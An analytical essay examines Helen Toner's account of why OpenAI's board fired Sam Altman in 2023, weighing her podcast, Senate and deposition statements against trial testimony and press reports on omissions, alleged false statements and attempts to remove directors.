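# Helen Toner's account of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and how far the evidence supports it

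## The firing of Sam Altman and what Toner has said about it

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. One of them was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She has since discussed the firing in the press, on a podcast, before a Senate subcommittee, and in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial). Her account is that Altman withheld some things from the board, misrepresented others and in some cases lied, though she has put this more strongly on some occasions than on others.

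### The board and the five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as a person, would benefit all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that this unusual structure was meant to protect the company's ability to stick to its mission, and that the board's job was to uphold that mission.

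Investors therefore had no seats on the board. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the charter required directors to represent the interests of "humanity", and the directors decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018; and Toner, who had joined in 2021. The independents made up half the board, and with Sutskever they had a majority.

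The four directors told Altman of the decision on a video call that Friday. He later testified that he called it "a terrible way to execute" the decision and that the board answered that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). The directors also removed Brockman as chair. Toner has acknowledged that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side beforehand and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She has said the four kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he had any inkling of it.

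Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, soon replaced her. Over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this "an option worth considering". On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it offered jobs to Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow.

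By then most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. The news site OODA Loop put the share at more than 90%, and OpenAI's new chair later put it at over 95%. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, reported that he said under oath he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

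Toner gave her own explanation of the letter six months later on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said staff heard early on that they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing, or the end of the company. By her account, some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares, while others loved their teams or cared about the work. She also said that people who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to say so because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Even if only some of this is true, the letter is limited as evidence. It shows that the staff wanted Altman back, but most of them had no way of knowing what he had told the directors.

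The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became the board's chair, set out its terms in messages to the company. Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director. The new board initially consisted of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. The new board also promised an independent review of the firing, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out.

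### Withholding, false statements and lies

Toner has accused Altman of withholding information from the board, making false statements to it, and lying to it. People who argue about her account often don't distinguish between these accusations. Withholding means not telling the board something it had reason to want to know, without saying anything false. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew at the time that it was untrue.

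Withholding information, making a false statement and lying each take different evidence to prove. To show withholding, one needs to establish what the directors knew and when, and then argue that the matter was important enough to report, which is partly a judgement about how boards ought to work. Showing that a statement was false requires a reasonably exact record of the words and of the facts. Showing that it was a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker believed, which outsiders seldom have. The board's phrase in November 2023, "not consistently candid", did not commit the board to claiming that Altman had lied, since a chief executive can fail to be candid without saying anything false.

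### What she said in the press and on the podcast

Toner said little at first. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with her in December 2023 under the headline "The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side", but WilmerHale was then starting its review and she had been advised to keep quiet, as Bilawal Sidhu, host of the TED AI Show, later explained. She did not make her detailed charges against Altman until May 2024, after the review had closed.

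The first of these to be published was Toner's article with McCauley, which appeared in The Economist on 26 May 2024. Most of it is an argument for regulation. They wrote that OpenAI had been the best candidate for a company that could govern itself, but that the experiment had failed because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote only briefly and generally about Altman himself, citing "long-standing patterns of behaviour" that they said had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They stood by the firing and, as Business Insider noted, cited statements from senior leaders at the company in support. They did not list incidents, and neither of them was under oath.

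Toner's interview on the TED AI Show came out two days later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduced a post in which Toner said she had recorded the episode a few weeks earlier, so she probably gave the interview before the Economist article appeared. Most of the episode is also about AI policy. But near the start she said that for years Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job by "withholding information", "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She then gave examples, adding that she could not share all of them. The table lists the examples she gave and the kind of charge her words amount to in each case.

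| Subject | What Toner said | Kind of charge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The board had no advance notice of the launch and learned of it on Twitter | Withholding |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Altman did not tell the board that he owned this venture fund, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company | Withholding, together with a claim she presents as untrue |
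| Safety processes | On multiple occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had | False statement |
| Her research paper, October 2023 | After it came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board | Lie |
| Two executives, October 2023 | They told the board that they could not trust him, spoke of a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and documents about instances of his lying and manipulation | Lies and manipulation, as others described them |
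| Earlier jobs | The startup investor Y Combinator had fired him, and managers at Loopt, his own startup, had twice asked its board to do so | Earlier conduct, from press reports |

Toner was not under oath when she gave this account. Of the four examples that concern Altman's dealings with the board, she used the word "lying" for one, the episode over her paper. She called what he told the board about safety processes "inaccurate", which leaves open whether he knew better. She also said that he could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any individual case, but that the four directors acted because, after years of this, they could no longer believe what he told them. In her view, that was unworkable for any board that relies mainly on its chief executive for information about the company, and worse for one with a duty to oversee the company independently.

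### What she said under oath

Toner first spoke under oath about OpenAI on 17 September 2024, as one of four witnesses before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) contains no allegation against Altman and names him only in a footnote, which quotes him on the dangers of AI. It covers how seriously AI companies take the prospect of AGI, how immature the science of measuring AI risk is, and which measures Congress should adopt, such as transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. One sentence draws on her time as an OpenAI director, which she said had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

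In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asks Toner what she had in mind with the sentence about guardrails. She first cites Microsoft's release of the model GPT-4 to users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Her second example is the rushed launch of a later model, GPT-4o, after she had left. Both examples are about companies under commercial pressure, and she does not accuse Altman of saying something untrue in either.

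Senator Josh Hawley then quoted Toner's podcast claim that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She said she would, as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She named the Deployment Safety Board as one process she had been thinking of and mentioned Microsoft's breach again, but she did not say what Altman had told the directors about it. Hawley also quoted Altman's assurances to the Senate about OpenAI's safety testing and asked whether they were accurate. She answered, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," and added that the real question was how much safety work is enough and who decides.

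Hawley's second question was about what Altman had told the Senate, while Toner's charge was about what he had told the board, so her testimony should not be read as a retraction. Still, she had the chance to repeat the charge under oath but did not.

She gave her fuller sworn account in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had funded and that the OpenAI defendants had enriched themselves. The firing was not the subject of the suit but became evidence largely because Altman's credibility mattered. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack that credibility. According to the Daily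 Journal, a legal newspaper, Musk was also trying to prove that OpenAI had concealed critical decisions from its own board.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality" and reported that Musk would appeal. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board, so the verdict is not evidence either way.

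On 6 May, Musk's lawyers started playing the video of Toner's 2025 deposition, and the judge told the jury to treat depositions just like live testimony. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports her testimony that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. In The Verge's live blog, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She took this as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

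Ortutay and O'Brien quoted Toner's testimony about the reasons for the firing: "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." She said the pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. Field and Lopatto summarized the courtroom account of the removal as primarily about the Startup Fund, but Toner herself did not name any episode as the main reason.

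On the stand on 12 May, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and attributed the firing to misunderstandings that he felt bad about. His denial addresses the charge of lying, but someone can withhold a good deal from a board without intending to deceive it.

### What changed between the versions

The core of Toner's account has stayed the same from the Economist article to the deposition. She says the board fired Altman over a pattern of conduct rather than any single cause, and that this conduct kept the board from doing its job. Hetzner noted that she also rejected the popular theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors into acting.

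The details have changed more. On the podcast she added the examples and the word "lying". At the Senate hearing she left out nearly everything about Altman's honesty. She returned to the subject under oath in the deposition, where she named Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns as the starting point. On the podcast she had mentioned only unnamed executives. She also described a further episode, the release of the model GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The courtroom reports by Piedmont Exedra, The Verge and the Associated Press do not show her repeating the stories about Altman's earlier jobs, which she knew only from the press. They also quote her on "honesty and candor" rather than on lying, but I would not rely on that difference, since lawyers' questions do much to shape a deposition.

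A claim about a pattern is also harder to test than a claim about one event, because disproving a single episode does not disprove the pattern. But the pattern consists only of its episodes, so if most of them turn out to have innocent explanations, little of it remains.

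## Whether Altman withheld information from the board

On the podcast, Toner said Altman never told the directors that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Her Senate testimony and later reporting added a third example, a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review. In each case, it matters whether the directors were uninformed, whether Altman should have told them, and whether he kept quiet on purpose.

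On the podcast, Toner gave all her examples under one general charge that included lying, so it was not quite clear what she was accusing Altman of. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) asked for clarification and reported in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* that Altman had withheld information about the fund and the launch, "but he did not lie about those". Mowshowitz did not name his source, but he was firmly on Toner's side and had little reason to soften the charge.

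The most detailed sceptical reading is Peter Hartree's *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* (2024). Hartree compared each claim in the interview with what was then public and looked for documents or named witnesses to support it. He found no "smoking gun", and his opinion of Altman improved slightly. (He disclosed that he owned some Microsoft shares.) He accepted that the board's complaint was about a pattern, but said he would find this more persuasive if there were plenty of solid evidence of medium-sized misconduct. Much of the evidence he had in 2024 was ambiguous, though some of it is less so now.

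### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In her deposition, Toner repeated that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised. Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported instead that she first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true, and she did not hear of it from Altman in either. Local News Matters (2026) linked her complaint to the release of "ChatGPT-4", but it seems to have confused ChatGPT with the model GPT-4, since the Daily Journal and The Verge both reported that she was talking about ChatGPT.

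Another former director, Shivon Zilis, has since supported Toner's account under oath. Zilis sat on the board from 2020 until 2023 and left before the firing. Robertson and colleagues reported that she testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally, and The Verge's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman* reports that the directors discussed it in a board meeting.

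Zilis is not a neutral witness. She has four children with Musk and has worked at three of his companies, and his lawyers called her and represented her. OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly challenged her over answers that differed from those in her deposition. But she considered Altman a friend and sent him a supportive message after the firing. More importantly, Altman does not seem to deny the basic fact.

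Altman replied in an interview after the podcast, saying that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events in general. On ChatGPT, however, he said that it had been a low-key research release, that nobody had expected what followed, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had already been available for about eight months. He did not say that he had told the directors about ChatGPT. He did say that he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan", which could sound like a denial, but he went on to describe a plan for the gradual release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training long before. Hartree took the reply as an acceptance of Toner's claim, and that reading seems right.

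How much this omission mattered is still disputed, and Altman has a reasonable case that it was minor. Developers had been able to build on GPT-3.5 since March 2022, so the launch gave the public an easier way to use an existing model. Hartree quoted reporting by The Atlantic that many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened. Some who did know set up a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT's later success makes the omission look more serious, but Altman could not have reported that success in advance.

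Even Mowshowitz, who thought the board was right to distrust Altman, wrote that Altman's failure to inform the board would not be egregious on its own. He still thought a chief executive should tell the board about new products, including research previews, and he called the omission a serious failure of process that mattered mainly as part of a pattern.

Hartree thought that not telling the board about the launch would clearly be misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation the board had set, and no such rule was public. That is still a good objection, though Zilis's testimony weakens it a little by suggesting that the directors complained at the time, rather than inventing the grievance a year later after falling out with Altman. But a complaint made after the launch does not prove that a rule existed before it. Toner's lack of surprise fits her claim that the board was habitually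 uninformed, but it also suggests that Altman was following OpenAI's usual practice rather than making a special effort to hide this product.

To supply the missing standard, Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofits are normally run. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He was answering on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. His standard is also too general to settle whether a research preview was important enough to report.

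There is little sign that Altman hid the launch on purpose. If even OpenAI's safety staff could miss it, the directors probably missed it because almost everyone at the company thought it was minor. The episode may matter more for judging Altman's later silences. If Zilis is right that the directors objected strongly, Altman knew from then on that they wanted to hear about such things, so it is less likely that he later stayed silent because he misjudged what interested them.

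### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies. By May 2023 it reported $175 million in commitments, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), and had backed the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. In a venture fund, the limited partners provide most of the money and the general partner controls how it is invested. This fund's limited partners were outsiders, including Microsoft. Federal securities filings showed that Altman owned the fund, although he had once called it a "corporate venture fund", which would lead most people to assume that OpenAI owned it. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that he raised the money himself and made the investment decisions.

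OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because it wanted to get started quickly and its unusual structure made this the easiest option. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. A filing dated 29 March 2024 removed him as owner, and Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, took over. Quartz quoted the company's statement that the arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". The arrangement had lasted more than two years, and it ended six weeks after Axios reported on it. This suggests that nobody at the company was in a hurry to change it, though it doesn't make OpenAI's explanation false.

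The directors seem to have found out by accident. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey told the story in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an excerpt, *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the board later discovered that Altman personally owned it. OpenAI had announced the fund in 2021, but the directors did not know who owned it. They could perhaps have found this in securities filings, but directors do not normally search those to learn who owns a fund with their organisation's name on it.

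Altman should have told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Even if he stood to make no money, he controlled which startups received investment under OpenAI's name, and his partners in the fund included OpenAI's largest backer. The board needed to know this to decide whether it created a conflict of interest. The case for telling the board is much clearer here than with the ChatGPT launch, because his ownership was a settled fact for the whole period and reporting it didn't depend on guessing how important a product would be.

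Toner also said that Altman had constantly claimed to have no financial interest in the company. People often confuse this claim with his Senate testimony in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Equity is a share in a company's ownership. A financial interest is broader, since someone can profit from a company's success without holding its shares, for example by investing in another company that holds them.

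Hartree searched for a public statement by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI and could not find one. He concluded that Toner's claim did not fairly describe Altman's public statements, but allowed that she might have meant private remarks to the board. That seems the more natural reading, because she was talking about what the directors had been led to believe. On that reading, her claim about his words depends largely on her own recollection, and the Senate transcript does not support it.

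Hartree was undecided about Altman's Senate answer. The charitable reading was that the answer was true and Kennedy's question was casual, almost a joke. The less charitable reading was that Altman must have expected the subject to come up and should have mentioned his indirect interests. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, took the second view at trial, challenging Altman for telling the Senate he had no equity without disclosing an indirect interest through another company he had invested in (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If Altman had such an interest, he could still truthfully say he had no equity, but not that he had no financial interest.

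None of this shows that Altman profited from the Startup Fund. Mowshowitz thought it sounded as if Altman had a financial interest in OpenAI through the fund, which would mean that he was not an independent director and that OpenAI was wrong to say most of its board was independent. OpenAI's statement, if true, answers the financial part of this concern. Hartree made the fair point that the company first gave its explanation during a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation, when lying would have been very risky. But the statement covers only profit and investment, and does not address control of the fund or why Altman never mentioned the arrangement to the directors.

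Asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested, Altman testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he recused himself from transactions as appropriate. In at least one case, the evidence supports him. Zilis testified about a proposed deal to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a stake. She disliked the deal but confirmed that the board knew about their interests and that neither of them voted on it.

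Altman's disclosure of his Helion investment shows that he knew how to tell the board about a conflict, which makes his silence about the fund look worse. But it also fits an innocent explanation, in which he reported investments that could make him money and did not think to report a legal formality that could not. Hartree's verdict on the fund in 2024 was a "shrug", but more evidence that the omission mattered has emerged since then, including Hagey's account of the dinner party and courtroom testimony that the fund was a leading reason for the firing. It is still unclear whether Altman intended to hide his ownership.

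### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with users of its Bing search engine in India. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review the model first. According to Microsoft, the companies set thresholds for what a model can do, and a model that reaches them needs a review before its first release or any later deployment. The review includes trying to find out what the model can do. Microsoft said this process had been in place since 2021, before the India test began.

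Toner brought up the missing approval again in her deposition. According to Local News Matters, she also said the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, which implies they were fairly loose at first.

Microsoft was mainly responsible for the breach. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, drawing on an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft at first denied that the India tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. Part of the confusion may come from Microsoft's earlier chat tests in India, which the company told Semafor had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models" (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*).

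Altman is accused of not telling the board about the breach. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's account, Altman and Brockman sat through a six-hour board meeting after the breach without mentioning it, and an independent director heard about it only in a hallway conversation afterwards. Madhyamam identified the director as Tasha McCauley and quoted the researcher Jacob Hilton as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". In her deposition, McCauley said more generally that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she described a nonprofit structure that could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

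The India test seems important enough that Altman should have reported it, because Microsoft had bypassed the joint safety review for OpenAI's most advanced model. Altman could not say, as he did of ChatGPT, that people had been using the model for months, and six hours was plenty of time to bring it up. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* listed the test among the red flags that led to the firing. Toner did not mention it on the podcast, so Hartree's evaluation does not cover what is probably the most serious of the three omissions.

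The evidence is weakest on what Altman knew. Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from lower in the company. Someone at OpenAI evidently knew by the end of the board meeting, since McCauley heard about it in the hallway. If Altman knew too, he left out something any director would have wanted to hear. If he did not, news of a safety breach had failed to reach the chief executive, which is a serious problem for a company but is not the same as withholding it from the board.

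## Whether Altman told the board things that were false

Toner also accused Altman of telling the directors things that were false. This is a more serious charge than withholding information, and four alleged statements have become public in enough detail to check.

| What Altman allegedly said | Who heard it | Who disputes it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | The directors | Toner | Hagey's book; McCauley's sworn evidence that he said it |
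| OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Mira Murati | Murati | Her sworn testimony; screenshots |
| McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | Sutskever | McCauley | McCauley's sworn evidence |
| He would talk to D'Angelo before anyone tried to remove him | Toner | Toner | Toner's sworn evidence |

Altman made the statement about GPT-4 Turbo to an executive, so even if it was false it supports Toner's charge only indirectly.

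### Safety approvals

Among the few facts about safety that a director could check were whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed a new model and with what result. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and colleagues took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe.

In *The Optimist*, Hagey wrote that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. She was probably referring to this when she spoke on the podcast of inaccurate information about safety processes, though she gave no details.

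McCauley has confirmed part of the story under oath. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from her deposition in which a lawyer listed six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the firing. Three were alleged misstatements, two were omissions, and one was Altman's stalling on adding a safety expert to the board. Asked about the claim about the three enhancements, McCauley answered, "Yes, that was a factor." She was agreeing to the lawyer's wording, but her answer supports the view that Altman made the claim. It does not show how she knew the claim was wrong, so the evidence for that is still Toner's check.

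Altman probably told the directors something false here. It is much less clear whether he lied, since he might have expected the other two approvals to come through or confused three related decisions.

The dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, dates from autumn 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

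Murati heard first-hand what each man told her. But two accounts can differ without either man lying, and someone repeating a lawyer's cautious advice can easily turn it into a flat "no review needed". The testimony also doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Musk's lawyer Molo nevertheless asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice). He may well be right, but his answer is not evidence that Altman did these things.

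### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner's research centre at Georgetown published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had written with two colleagues. It examined how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable by taking steps that would hurt them if they didn't mean what they promised. In one passage, the paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. It criticised the rush among AI companies after ChatGPT's release and praised Anthropic for having held back its own chatbot, Claude.

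Altman objected to the paper. That November, The New York Times reported that he had written to colleagues calling it dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He added that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight.

Sutskever also disliked the paper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which covers parts of his testimony of 1 October 2025, he said he remembered it for praising Anthropic and thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had a reason for wanting her gone that Sutskever, who later opposed him, shared. Toner's complaint is about how Altman tried to remove her.

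The first accounts of Altman telling the board false things came from unnamed people. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, which McCauley told them was false. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. The same month, The New Yorker reported that several directors had compared notes, and that some felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal. Someone familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had been ham-fisted but had not tried to manipulate the board.

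The sworn evidence is better because the witnesses are named, but it covers less. In the extracts Heath published, McCauley agreed that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner should "obviously" leave. According to Robertson and colleagues, the jury heard that he had said this to Sutskever. The sworn evidence therefore covers one listener and one misquoted director, whereas the New Yorker had described several, and Toner had said on the podcast that Altman lied to "other board members".

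McCauley is the best witness to whether she made the remark, but she did not hear what Altman told Sutskever. Sutskever did, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about his and Altman's discussion of Toner's departure, he answered, "I don't remember the specifics." The evidence that Altman attributed the remark to McCauley therefore seems to rest on what Sutskever told the other directors in 2023, when his memory was fresh but he already wanted Altman out. The allegation is still more likely true than not, because McCauley has consistently denied making the remark and the person who spoke for Altman's side in 2023 did not deny that Altman had lobbied against Toner.

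In her deposition, Toner described an earlier attempt to remove a director, D'Angelo. By her account, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, a product built on other companies' language models. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only when someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and D'Angelo's company was not doing that. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

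Toner testified that she then persuaded Altman on the phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either never done so or complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that he and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

The broken promise is weak evidence of lying, since it was a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it. It matters more as evidence that similar trouble had occurred before the dispute over Toner's paper. D'Angelo, who stayed on the board after Altman returned, is also in a position to contradict Toner.

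### What the executives told the board

On the podcast, Toner said that two executives had brought the board documents and spoken of "psychological abuse". She did not name them, but they were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reported Toner's testimony that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

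Sutskever testified that after he talked to the independent directors, either D'Angelo or all three asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began with the charge that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He thought the board should fire Altman for his conduct.

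Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year. His deposition suggests a slightly different history, in which he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but compiled the memo because the directors asked for it. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so he was hardly a neutral investigator in 2023. By the time of the trial, however, he had financial reasons to avoid harming OpenAI. He owned about $7 billion of the company and had said in the deposition that it was probably paying his lawyers, but he still confirmed what he had written.

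At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the memo's contents had come from, and he usually named Murati. He said she had given him most or all of the screenshots, including every one in the section on GPT-4 Turbo and, he thought, the texts between Altman and Brockman. She was also his source for the claim that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who co-founded Anthropic. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever based this on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and never asked Lightcap about it.

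He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati that the memo described. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain other employees, but he did not know whether they had. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view.

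The memo did contain something Sutskever had seen for himself. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer cut the questioning short. Altman may have lied to one of them, changed his mind, or told each man what that man wanted to hear. Sutskever also had a personal stake, since he believed Altman was undermining him.

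### Where Murati supports Toner

Murati's evidence matters because many of the memo's charges began with her. Under oath, she supported Toner on several points. She said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She also testified that he undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Well before the crisis, in a document dated September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman, she had complained of "constant panic" and asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she didn't hear them from others.

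Murati did not share Toner's conclusion. She called her concerns "completely management related", wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify firing him. Her signature came first on the staff letter demanding his return. Toner found this exasperating, and testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that her own choice would help decide it.

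Murati had played down her part before. In March 2024, after The New York Times reported on it, she told staff that she had never reached out to the board to give feedback about Altman. She said she had only answered directors who asked, and had told them nothing Altman did not already know. Her lawyer also denied that she had gone to the board to get him fired. Sutskever, who was himself a director, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He may have been the one who asked her, so these statements don't strictly contradict his testimony, but they gave a misleading impression of how much she had contributed.

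Murati's change of tone makes her testimony harder for either side to rely on. She now runs a competing AI company, so she may have a reason to criticise Altman, but she was already complaining about him in 2022, before they were rivals. She also wanted him to stay as chief executive, so she is unlikely to have invented the story about GPT-4 Turbo to get rid of him.

The reported testimony does not support the phrase "psychological abuse". Sutskever does not use it in the published parts of his deposition, and press accounts of Murati's evidence do not include it. Under oath, the two described manipulation, undermining and inconsistency, which are serious but milder. McCauley came closer to Toner's language when she spoke of a "culture of lying and a culture of deceit" in which employees copied Altman, though the board heard about this culture from others.

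### How many separate sources there are

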